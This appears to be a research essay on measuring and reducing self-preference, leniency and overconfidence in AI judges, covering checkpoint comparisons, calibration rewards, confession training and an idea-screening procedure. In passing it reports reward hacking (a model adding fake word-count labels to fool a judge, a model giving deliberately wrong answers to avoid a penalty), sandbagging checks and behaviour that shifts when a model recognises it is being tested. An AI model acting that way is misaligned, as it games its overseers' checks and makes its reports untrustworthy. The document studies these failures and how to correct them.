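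A direct test would train two judges from one base model, one on lay readers' choices between passages and the other on experts' choices between the same passages. The base model and both judges would then score new stories for originality. If only the lay-trained judge scored smooth and elaborate stories higher than the base model did, the raters' taste would be the likely cause. If both judges scored all the stories higher, the training method would be a more likely cause. If the base model already favoured elaborate stories, as CLAUS favoured elaborate answers without any helpfulness training, at least part of the bias would have another source.

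## How to test whether helpfulness training causes the bias

The most direct test is to take checkpoints of one model from before and after preference training, have both rate the same works, and compare their ratings with a reference judgement. Comparing two finished chat models can't show whether helpfulness training causes the bias, because they usually differ in size, pretraining data and much else.

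### The checkpoint design

The works should come from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint, an unrelated model and people. Both checkpoints should rate every work, first with no author named, then with a label saying that the evaluator wrote it, and then with a label naming another model. Because the layout of a conversation can matter more than a label, researchers should also repeat the test with each work placed in the assistant's turn. Experts should rate the same works without labels.

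The unlabelled ratings measure leniency and self-preference, while the labels and the layout measure self-attribution bias. Adding a user who hopes for praise would test for sycophancy.

Few developers publish the necessary checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes them for its Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, along with OLMo 2's pretraining data. Comparing the checkpoints just before and just after DPO would be most useful because it isolates the effect of preference training, which Skew's comparisons of base and chat models couldn't do.

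The preferences used to train Tülu 3 came mostly from GPT-4o's ratings, not from people. So even if DPO didn't change how Tülu 3 rates its own work, training on human preferences could still inflate another model's self-ratings.

Researchers who can train models could run a controlled experiment. They would start from one fine-tuned checkpoint and train one copy on ordinary human comparisons, a second on the same comparisons with the preferred response chosen at random, and a third on the ordinary comparisons without any that assess somebody's work. If only the first copy came to rate its own work more generously, rewards for favourable assessments would be the likely cause. If the first and third both did, a general preference for pleasant answers would be enough to explain the bias. If all three did, that would suggest the raters' preferences weren't the cause.

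Researchers could also test the reward model directly by giving it two assessments of an idea that differ only in the rating, such as 5 and 8. If it scores the 8 higher even for weak ideas, training with a weaker KL penalty should inflate ratings more. If it scores the 5 higher, any inflation needs another explanation.

### What changed in the invented example

Suppose the ratings in the invented example came from a checkpoint before preference training. After training, the model writes a new set of ideas, and the experts consider them somewhat better than the old ones.

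| | Model's mean score | Experts' mean score | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the model's own ideas | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Before: others' ideas | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| After: the model's own ideas | 7.9 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| After: others' ideas | 7.0 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

Leniency rose from 0.8 to 1.8, but self-preference stayed at 0.6 (1.4 − 0.8 before training, 2.4 − 1.8 after). The model's ratings of its own ideas rose by 1.5 points, of which 0.5 reflects better ideas and 1.0 reflects leniency towards everyone's ideas. Someone who looked only at those ratings might wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to favour itself.

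The rise in leniency doesn't depend on the experts' scores. Both checkpoints rated the same ideas by other authors, so the experts' 5.2 cancels out:

(7.0 − 5.2) − (6.0 − 5.2) = 7.0 − 6.0 = 1.0

We still need the experts' scores to tell whether the higher ratings are less accurate. If the experts had given these ideas 7.5, the same rise would have brought the model's ratings closer to theirs. We also need their scores for the model's own ideas, because those ideas changed between the two checkpoints.

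### A lower bar or poorer discrimination

After training, a model may call more old ideas new because it needs less evidence to do so, or because it has become worse at telling new ideas from old ones. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that the model estimates how new each idea is and calls the idea new if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

Let H be the share of new ideas that the judge calls new, and F the share of old ideas that it calls new. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

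d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

D-prime measures how well the judge separates new from old. The criterion measures how much evidence the judge requires before it answers "new", and a negative value means that it leans towards that answer.

Suppose that a checkpoint calls 70% of new ideas and 30% of old ideas new before preference training, and 88% and 55% afterwards.

| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
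|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: 70% and 30% | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 | 0 |
| After: 88% and 55% | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.05 | −0.65 |

The judge can tell new ideas from old as well as before, but its bar for approving them is lower, as the helpfulness hypothesis predicts. If the figures had instead become 55% and 45%, the judge would also have approved more old ideas, but d′ would have fallen to 0.25 and c would have stayed at 0, meaning that the judge had become worse at telling new ideas from old but no more lenient.

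Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion can both change at once, even without training. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* give a d′ of about 2.8 and a criterion of 0.5 with the plain prompt, but 1.1 and −0.7 inside the Idea Novelty Checker. A study comparing checkpoints therefore has to keep the prompt and the search results fixed, and should repeat the comparison with several prompts.

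A low criterion isn't necessarily a bias. If mistakes in both directions are equally costly and a share p of the ideas is new, the best bar is

best c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d′

The best criterion is 0 when half the ideas are new, but about 1.3 when only 20% are. A checkpoint's criterion might fall because its estimate of the share of new ideas has risen, so the prompt should state that share.

Researchers can easily collect old ideas by describing published methods in fresh words. For new ideas, they can use accepted papers that reviewers praised as original, as long as the judge is given only earlier literature. The two formulas assume that the judge's impressions vary as much for new ideas as for old ones. If they don't, moving the bar alone can change d′. Researchers can check this assumption by asking for ratings instead of a yes or no, then calculating H and F at every cut-off.

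### Adjusting for the quality of the work

The subtraction in the invented example assumes a slope, β, of 1. The regression in *Play Favorites* estimates the slope instead, and researchers can compare two checkpoints by letting each of its terms change:

score = δ + β × reference + γ × own + after × (Δδ + Δβ × reference + Δγ × own) + error

As before, γ is self-preference, and "after" is 1 for the later checkpoint and 0 for the earlier one. If the researchers express the reference as a distance from the experts' average, Δδ is the change in leniency towards average work. If only Δβ is nonzero, that would mean training had squeezed or stretched the scale. In the invented example, Δδ is 1.0 and the other two changes are zero.

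Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied the original regression to 5,364 responses from nine chat models, each rated by three people. Self-preference was positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost absent in two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, mainly because Llama marked down the faithfulness of its own responses. The effects were small, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, the top of the scale, so a shift of about 0.02 could reverse the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

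Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families. A checkpoint study needs a separate term for this family preference, because the other checkpoint is a different model from the same family as the evaluator.

The researchers couldn't trace these biases to training because they had only finished models to study. Most models acting as judges favoured their own work less on summaries than on open-ended questions. The researchers suspected that the models had trained on the older summarisation datasets, which might have corrected the bias, but they couldn't test this without the models' training data and methods. A fully open model family such as OLMo would provide both for its own models.

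Random errors in the experts' scores can make an improvement in the model's ideas look like a growing bias. If only 60% of the variation in those scores reflects real quality, the regression will estimate a slope of 0.6 when the true slope is 1. In the invented example, the model's ideas are 0.3 points better than others' after training. The regression would attribute only 0.18 points of that difference to quality and the other 0.12 to self-preference. Before training, the model's ideas were 0.2 points worse than others', which would lower the self-preference estimate by 0.08. The estimate would therefore rise from 0.52 to 0.72, although the true value was 0.6 both times. Averaging more experts' scores reduces this error, and subtracting group means avoids it but requires assuming the slope.

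Yang and colleagues avoid the slope by using pairs of equally good responses. They count a judge as choosing its own response only if it does so in both presentation orders. They then subtract a baseline, which is how often the judge chooses a designated response in both orders when both responses come from other models. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own responses and nine significantly favoured those of other models.

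The subtraction is meant to remove the judge's general preference for some style, but it can't do so as the paper defines it. The baseline includes each pair of other models' responses twice, designating a different response each time. If the judge picks the same response both times, exactly one of the two comparisons counts toward the baseline. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers.

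This matters for checkpoints because training can make a judge more consistent. If a judge is consistent on 10% of pairs and picks its own response in 70% of those, its self-preference is 7% − 5% = 2 points. If it later becomes consistent on 80% of pairs and still picks its own response in 70% of those, its score rises eightfold to 56% − 40% = 16 points, even though its preference hasn't changed. Llama 3.2 3B was rarely consistent. It chose its own response twice in only 0.7% of pairs, and its baseline was also 0.7%, so its near-zero score is little evidence of fairness. Researchers should report both the rate of consistency and how often the judge picks its own response among its consistent choices.

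Yang and colleagues' choice of reference is also unsuitable here, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both chat assistants. If preference training gives models a shared taste, these two would share it with the later checkpoint, and using their scores as the reference could hide the bias under study. The evaluator-quality baseline doesn't require such a reference for questions with an answer key, but essays and research ideas have to be scored by people. That is more expensive. The two models scored 2,000 responses for $77.81, and the researchers estimate that people would have cost $5,000–7,500.

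### Problems that could mislead the researchers

Base models often fail to give a readable rating. One remedy is to ignore the text they produce and read the probability, P(k), that the model assigns to each possible rating k:

expected score = Σ k × P(k) / Σ P(k)

The denominator is the total probability of all valid ratings. If it is very small, the expected score isn't meaningful. A few worked examples in the prompt can raise this probability, but they also affect how generously the model rates, so every checkpoint needs the same examples. The checkpoints just before and after DPO can both follow instructions, which is another reason to rely mainly on comparing those two.

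A ceiling on the scale can hide a bias. If training had raised the ratings in the invented example by 3 points instead of 1, others' ideas would average 9.0 and the model's own 9.9. But the scale stops at 10, so many of the model's own ideas couldn't get the full increase. If their average ended up at 9.5, self-preference would seem to fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Weak ideas leave more room for ratings to rise, so the test set should include plenty of them. Comparing ideas in pairs also removes the ceiling, but it can't detect leniency.

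Preference training changes how a model writes as well as how it judges, so the later checkpoint may rate a work higher because it is written in the style that training taught. An unrelated model could rewrite every work in a common format to help test this. If the rise in ratings disappeared after rewriting, style would be the likely reason. Length may be less of a concern, at least in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data. The model judges rated longer responses higher, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

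Some ideas will have appeared in the pretraining data that both checkpoints share, so much of the effect of that exposure should cancel out when researchers compare the checkpoints. It won't cancel out if the preference data contains the same works, which researchers can check only when the developer has published that data.

Experts' standards may also shift during the study. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate two sets of ideas a few weeks apart. Each set contained AI-generated ideas and the same human-written idea, and participants weren't told beforehand about the repeat. The human-written idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

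The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero, so this isn't strong evidence of drift, despite the paper's title. The study gives better evidence that individual ratings are noisy. The reliability of the repeated ratings was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores, and a researcher's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the researcher had changed their mind.

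Even an uncertain drift in ratings can distort a comparison. Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted their system to choose ideas that matched the first ratings, and the chosen ideas then scored 0.29 points higher. If participants had not rated one idea in both rounds, this would have looked like an improvement. After subtracting each participant's change in rating for that idea, the researchers found a difference of −0.16 points, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

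In the invented example, the experts' scores for the model's own ideas rose from 5.0 to 5.5. If the experts had rated the second set later and become 0.44 points more generous, the new ideas would score only 5.06 by the original standard. Their excess would be 2.84 and self-preference would be 1.04, so drift would have hidden a rise of 0.44.

The simplest protection against drift in the ratings is to have each expert rate all the works in one shuffled session. If that is impossible, the experts should rerate some of the same ideas each time. One repeated idea per person is barely enough. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the drift had a standard error of about 0.28 points, calculated from the interval they report. Five repeated ideas per person would reduce it to about 0.13 if the errors were independent.

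### What developers measure

Anthropic tests whether its models favour themselves, but its published tests compare finished models. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates such tests. A language model reads a description of the behaviour, invents scenarios and plays the user. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and the main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

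A typical scenario for testing "self-preferential bias" gives a model several similar abstracts of a research paper, labels one as the model's own, and asks it to pick the best. The researchers ran 100 scenarios three times on each of 16 models. Since the label is made up, the test measures how the label affects the choice, not whether a model prefers its own writing. The researchers also didn't measure how often a model picks the same abstract without the label. A model choosing at random among four abstracts would pick the one labelled as its own a quarter of the time.

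Gupta and colleagues used examples modelled on a test in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety) and reproduced the test's ranking of four Claude models. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased, and remained so in nearly every variation of the test, but the order of the other three depended heavily on how much reasoning the model running the test used. That model was Claude Opus 4.1, one of the four being ranked. Its scores had correlated well with human scores, at 0.86, on 40 transcripts about various behaviours.

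More reasoning reduced the bias in Claude Sonnet 4, unlike in Khullar and colleagues' test with insecure code. The model more often recognised a conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than spreading its choices more evenly. Declining is sensible when the conflict is obvious, but the model may not do it in a pipeline that never mentions who wrote the work. Sonnet 4.5 showed less bias in transcripts where it seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so its low score may partly reflect that recognition.

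Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports a test for self-preference, which the company repeated for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Mythos card, the test compares a model's ratings of transcripts when it is told that Claude wrote them with its ratings when it isn't told. Telling the model raised ratings by less than 0.2 points out of ten for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, by more for Sonnet 4.6, and by the most for Haiku 4.5.

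A model's bias towards its developer differs from bias towards its own work. *Section 4a*, from the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview's remaining "self-serving bias" was mostly reluctance to criticise Anthropic. *The Quiet Bundling*, an independent test of two coding agents, found that neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.3 rated code more favourably when the code came from its own company.

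Anthropic also looks for errors in the opposite direction. It reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging or dismissive. A checkpoint study that looked only for inflated ratings would miss this kind of change.

Anthropic already has the checkpoints for a direct test. The online commentary *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's system card on a check for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), for which Anthropic drew transcripts from two partly trained snapshots and the final model. Anthropic could use snapshots from before and after preference training to rate the same set of ideas. This would require a panel of experts but no new training.

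## How to reduce overrating

Changing what training rewards can remove a bias at its source, but only developers can do it. People who use a finished model can instead change how they ask it for a judgement. The remedy also has to match the bias. For example, starting a fresh conversation can reduce self-attribution bias, but it won't make a model stricter if it is lenient toward all work.

### Correcting the reward for confidence

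Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour responses with high confidence ratings, and they tried two ways to correct this. The first retrains the reward model on pairs of better and worse responses. The researchers make two copies of each response, one with a high confidence rating h and one with a low rating l, and minimise

loss = −log σ(R(better, h) − R(better, l)) − log σ(R(worse, l) − R(worse, h))

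R is the reward model's score, and σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence on the better response, and low above high on the worse one. Before retraining, Llama's reward model gave the high rating a higher score on 94% of the worse responses, and afterwards on 38%. On the better responses, that share also fell, from 97% to 64%, so the model rewarded justified confidence less often too.

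The second remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence rating from the response, scores what remains, and then adjusts the reward:

reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the rating, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and "average" is a running average of recent scores. Suppose the average is 1.0 and a response scores 0.4. The model's reward drops to −0.08 if it claimed a confidence of 0.9, but rises to 0.76 if it claimed 0.2.

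The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for Llama's direct answers, with accuracy in brackets.

| Questions | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.173 (76.4%) | 0.121 (77.1%) | 0.046 (77.0%) |
| Common misconceptions | 0.425 (46.5%) | 0.399 (47.0%) | 0.349 (44.6%) |
| Professional knowledge | 0.408 (50.5%) | 0.385 (50.2%) | 0.332 (48.0%) |
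| School mathematics | 0.884 (11.0%) | 0.839 (11.9%) | 0.803 (10.5%) |

Both remedies reduced the error, but most of it remained except on the common-sense questions. With the adjusted reward, Llama got about 10% of the mathematics problems right, while its implied mean confidence was still about 91%. On the questions about misconceptions, the adjustment lowered Llama's confidence without making it a better guide to which answers were right. The AUROC there was 0.49, no better than chance.

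Neither remedy needs correct answers, so developers could use either one on essays and research ideas. But the standard would then be the raters' preferences, and if raters chose a flattering assessment over an accurate one, either remedy would train the model to be confident in its flattery. The second remedy also compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry formula only fixes the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. A poor answer could therefore count as above average if scores for its prompt are generally high.

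Both remedies also push confidence up or down without specifying how far. Under the second formula, a model gets the highest reward by reporting complete certainty even when its expected score is only slightly above average.

### Rewards for accurate probabilities

A proper scoring rule solves this problem, because the best expected result comes from stating the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which penalises a stated confidence c by (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is p, then

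expected penalty = p × (1 − p) + (c − p)²

Under a squared-error scoring rule, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.24. Stating either 90% or 30% raises it to 0.33 (0.24 + 0.09), so the rule penalizes underconfidence as much as equal overconfidence.

On its own, however, this penalty has a serious flaw: a model can avoid it entirely by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of zero. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B with only the Brier penalty, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four sets of questions. Under rewards that allow this, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

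*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer, which gives the combined reward from earlier, z − (c − z)². A model that states its true probability of being correct, p, then earns p − p × (1 − p) = p² on average. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success earns 0.36 on average and a deliberate error earns nothing, so trying earns more whenever the model has some chance of success.

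Weighting the Brier penalty too heavily can reduce accuracy. If the penalty counts double, the average reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Tan and colleagues tested the double penalty on factual questions from which they had removed some of the evidence. With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy was 63% on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones. It was nearly the same with the single penalty (63% and 20%) but fell to 53% and 10% with the double penalty.

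Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on similar questions. The model had an ECE of 0.37 when rewarded only for correctness and 0.03 when trained with their combined reward, while accuracy fell slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Telling the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so the new reward mattered far more than the instruction. The combined reward also made answers longer, at 249 tokens each instead of 92, but a version without the analysis used only 113 and still had an ECE of 0.09.

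The benefit carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 46 to 21 percentage points. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence the model states while it is still reasoning.

These rewards address overconfidence, but they require known answers, which novelty judgments don't have. Developers could instead reward a judge for keeping the squared difference between its score and an expert panel's small, which would discourage leniency. However, this reward could preserve the clustering of scores near the middle of the scale seen on RINoBench, because middle scores keep squared errors small.

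It might work better to have the judge estimate the probability of something people can check, such as a specialist finding an earlier version of the idea within two hours. A proper scoring rule would apply directly to these estimates. However, training would need thousands of such searches, which would be expensive.

### Rewards for admitting faults

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from the task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training in which a model answers a request and then writes a "confession", which lists what a good answer should have achieved and whether the model achieved it. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if it admits a fault.

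In one experiment, the team deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words, and it learned to fool the judge by adding a label such as "(12)" to sentences with a different number of words. The judge became worse at spotting failures as training continued, but the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge graded them. Barak and colleagues explain that checking a specific admission is easier than finding the fault without help.

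Confessions might help with sycophancy, when a model praises a draft that it could recognise as weak. They should help much less with honest mistakes, because the team found that confessions fail more often when the model is genuinely confused. For example, a model with no information about an earlier paper can't confess that it was wrong to call the same idea new. The developer also produced these results itself, on tasks such as following instructions rather than grading essays or ideas.

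In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to assess its own mathematical proofs. They had noticed that a model that wrote and reviewed a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find the flaws. The bias therefore appeared in work with a fairly objective standard, though the model could still fix faults when a verifier pointed them out.

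The researchers began with the verifier. Mathematicians marked model-written proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for a fatal flaw, and the verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's mark − mathematicians' mark|

This reward has a loophole too, because the verifier could invent a fault in a bad proof and still earn full reward for giving the right mark. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark. By that model's scores, the quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its marks stayed just as accurate.

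They then trained the proof-writing model to produce a proof and a review of it, with

reward = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × closeness of self-mark × quality of review

The verifier grades the proof, so the model can't raise its reward just by giving itself a high grade. If a proof has a fatal flaw and the model claims full marks, its reward is 0. If the model instead gives the proof a grade of 0 and describes the flaw accurately, its reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate review gets a reward of 1.

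After this training, the model could choose well among its own proofs. The researchers took 32 attempts at each of a set of competition problems, and the attempts the model rated highest scored well above the average attempt. However, the trained verifier gave those scores, and it might miss the same errors as the model. Human experts' assessments of the final proofs are better evidence. The experts found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it usually identified real faults in the proofs it could not complete.

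The reward for self-marking still doesn't encourage a model to express doubt. Suppose the model estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed. A self-mark of 1 has an expected closeness of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a self-mark of 0.5, so the model does better by claiming full marks. A proper scoring rule would give the highest expected reward for reporting 60%.

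Developers could train a novelty judge in a similar way, because checking whether a cited paper contains an idea is much easier than finding that paper. Confirming that an idea is new is harder. Shao and colleagues automatically label a proof correct when repeated checks find no real fault, and these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But repeated searches for an earlier version of an idea could all miss the same obscure paper.

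### Changing what the judge sees

Someone using a finished model can start by asking for the review in a new conversation. This addresses self-attribution bias, which was largest when the work appeared in the model's own earlier turn. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a review in a new conversation clearly outperformed a second review in the original one, and that reviewing twice in the original conversation showed no clear gain over reviewing once. The two kinds of review also differed in the language used, which may explain part of the gap.

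Reviewing the work in a new session takes little effort, but the model won't have the earlier discussion, so the user has to restate what the work was meant to achieve. A new session also can't remove the model's leniency or its preference for its own style. If the user opens with "here's my idea", they replace self-attribution bias with a risk of sycophancy.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade an agent on signals recorded in external systems, not on the agent's account of what it did. This should reduce the leniency that comes from believing the agent. This approach works when there are test results or experiment logs to check, but a research idea that nobody has tried has no such record.

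Users can also tell the judge to ignore who wrote the work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a test of this with 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. Models wrote new summaries for the top of each résumé from the rest of its content, then chose between their own summary and the human one. The researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of choosing each, adjusted for features of text quality. They repeated the test with an instruction not to infer whether a human or an AI had written the text, and again with a majority vote that added two small Llama models.

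| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction takes no effort to add and helped every judge, but by very different amounts, so a user can't assume it will work on another model without testing it.

Much of the majority vote's apparently greater effect could come from added noise. If the two small models tossed coins, they would disagree half the time and leave the decision to the large model. The rest of the time, they would agree and decide the result at random. This would halve the bias, to 41 points for GPT-4o, without making any of the judges fairer. It would also reduce the accuracy of a judge that is right 90% of the time to 70%. The measured biases were lower than coin tosses would produce, so the small models probably contributed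 more than noise. Xu and colleagues don't report how accurately the panels picked the better summary, so it's unclear whether the vote improved the decisions.

The study's comparisons between models also suggest that "self-preference" is partly a preference for model-written text in general. GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. Using another company's model as the judge might therefore do little to help applicants who wrote their own résumés.

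Another prompt change is to have the judge compare responses on one quality at a time. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The method requires no retraining, but the judge has to make more decisions. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because their measure of self-preference also falls when a judge's choices become less consistent across the two orders in which the responses are shown.

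### Other judges and comparisons in pairs

A judge from another model family should help with self-preference and self-attribution bias, because it can't recognise the work as its own. Neither using such a judge nor averaging the scores of several judges will help with a bias that most models share. If every judge on a panel rates ideas 0.8 points too high, the panel's average will also be 0.8 points too high.

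Even random-looking mistakes tend to coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that together they provided only about 2.2 independent votes' worth of information. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges of responses amounted to 3.51 independent ones. The usual formula for judges whose errors all have the same correlation ρ is

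effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ten judges are worth only 3.51 independent ones, the correlation between them (ρ) is about 0.21. At that correlation, a hundred judges would still be worth fewer than five. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Two or three judges from different companies are probably worth paying for, but a unanimous panel of ten is much weaker evidence than it looks.

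Comparing ideas in pairs removes the effect of being equally lenient towards all of them, because the judge only has to say which is better. Yang and colleagues note that comparisons are generally more stable than scores but can depend on which response comes first, so the judge needs to compare each pair in both orders. Comparing every pair of 100 ideas this way takes 9,900 comparisons. The method also always produces a winner, even if all 100 ideas are old.

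### Better information about novelty

Searching the literature helps when a model doesn't know about earlier work, a problem that telling it to be fair can't fix. But in the novelty tests described earlier, judges sometimes did badly even when they had the right papers, and search results sometimes misled them. A search is most useful when it finds a specific paper that a person can read.

*Think-Probe-Respond* proposes a way to keep scores from clustering in the middle of the scale. The judge model first reasons about the idea without giving a score. A simple classifier, trained on expert scores, then uses the model's internal activations at the last token of this reasoning to predict one of five novelty categories. A program inserts that category's description into the model's output, and the model writes a justification for it.

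Across nine open models, the method's average F1 score was 22.3% higher than that of the best alternative for each model, at roughly 22 out of 100 compared with roughly 18, which is about the level of random guessing. Prompted models rarely identified ideas in the highest and lowest categories, but the method identified some. For instance, Gemma 3 27B reached an F1 of 25 on the most novel ideas with the method.

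The classifier may just be predicting from the idea's content, rather than detecting what the researchers call the model's latent belief. If the verdict emerged from the reasoning, it shouldn't be available before the reasoning begins. But reading the activations at the very start of the reasoning worked slightly better than reading them at the end for Gemma 3 12B, and about as well for gpt-oss-20b.

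Besides the expert scores, the method needs access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. The test covered only machine learning. Because the model writes its justification after receiving the verdict, a persuasive justification is not evidence that the verdict is right.

### Correcting too far

Models don't all err in the same direction when they rate their own work. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own summaries with other evaluators' ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured its own summaries, while Llama 3.1 70B marked its own down. Subtracting a point from every rating would be a simple way to counter Claude's bias, but it would make Llama's worse.

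Telling a judge to be harsh has a similar risk, because it may make the judge stricter without making it better at telling new ideas from old ones. In the earlier signal detection example, a lenient judge called 88% of new ideas and 55% of old ideas new. Suppose a stern prompt raises its criterion from −0.65 to 0.65 and leaves its sensitivity unchanged. The judge would then call 45% of new ideas and 12% of old ideas new. If 10 of 100 ideas were new, it would call about 11 old ideas new instead of 50, but it would also reject more than half of the new ones.

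Training can also overcorrect. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that penalize overclaiming more than underclaiming. One of them gives a model that states confidence c a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, claiming 90% lowers its expected reward by 0.25 compared with claiming 60%, but claiming 30% lowers it by only 0.08. Under the Brier score, both errors would lower it by 0.09.

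Models trained with such rewards were generally less overconfident. However, on the easy problems in one difficult mathematics set, they were only 33% accurate, compared with 53% for models rewarded for correctness alone. The reward gives no incentive to answer wrongly, so the lower accuracy may reflect a problem with the training process. Developers need to check accuracy as well as calibration.

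### Screening 100 generated ideas

Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas from a model, can ask two experts to read roughly 30 of them, and wants to develop five. The following procedure combines the remedies that take fewer resources. Its figures are invented and based on ten of the 100 ideas being new.

1. Write down what counts as new, including which literature matters and how much of an idea an earlier paper must contain to rule it out. Discard the generating model's own ratings. Have an unrelated model rewrite every idea in the same plain format, stating the problem, the proposed method and the claimed difference from earlier work.

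2. Add 40 test ideas in that format. Take 20 from published methods, described in fresh words. Take the other 20 from recent papers that reviewers praised as original and that appeared after the judges' training data ends. Any literature search for these 20 must exclude the papers themselves and everything later.

3. Choose two judges from different families, neither of them the generator's. Give each idea a new conversation, and don't mention who wrote it or what anyone hopes to hear. Tell the judge that about one idea in ten is new. Ask it to name the closest earlier paper and what remains different, and only then to give a verdict.

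4. Look at the test ideas before the real ones. Suppose each judge approves 16 of the 20 new ideas and 6 of the 20 old ones. With so few, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92% and from 15% to 52%, but this is enough to expose a judge that approves nearly everything. If a judge approves new and old ideas at similar rates, a stricter prompt won't help, and the experts would do as well with a random sample. If the prompt needs changing, test the new version on fresh examples.

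5. Keep the ideas that both judges approve. If their errors were independent, about 6 new and 8 old ideas would remain. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, the result is less impressive:

| | New ideas | Old ideas | Share that is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| After the first judge | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| After both judges | 7 | 16 | 30% |

6. Search the literature for each of the 23 remaining ideas. Read the papers that the judges named, and look for the whole combination, not just its separate parts. Drop an idea only when a particular paper contains it.

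7. Draw ten of the 77 rejected ideas at random and search for those as well. At the assumed rates, only three of the rejected ideas are new, and there is less than a 5% chance that the sample includes two or more of them. If it does, the judges are probably too harsh, and the researcher should relax the prompt and repeat the screening.

8. Give the experts the surviving ideas and the ten rejected ones in one shuffled list, without the models' verdicts. Ask them to score novelty separately from promise, and to discuss the ideas on which they disagree. If they have time for only some of the survivors, comparisons in pairs can help to choose which. Even 23 ideas need only 506 comparisons, counting both orders.

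9. Develop the five ideas that the experts consider most promising among those that survived the search. In the notes for each one, write "no earlier version found", with the date and the databases searched, instead of a novelty score. Anyone who later finds an earlier paper can then correct the record.
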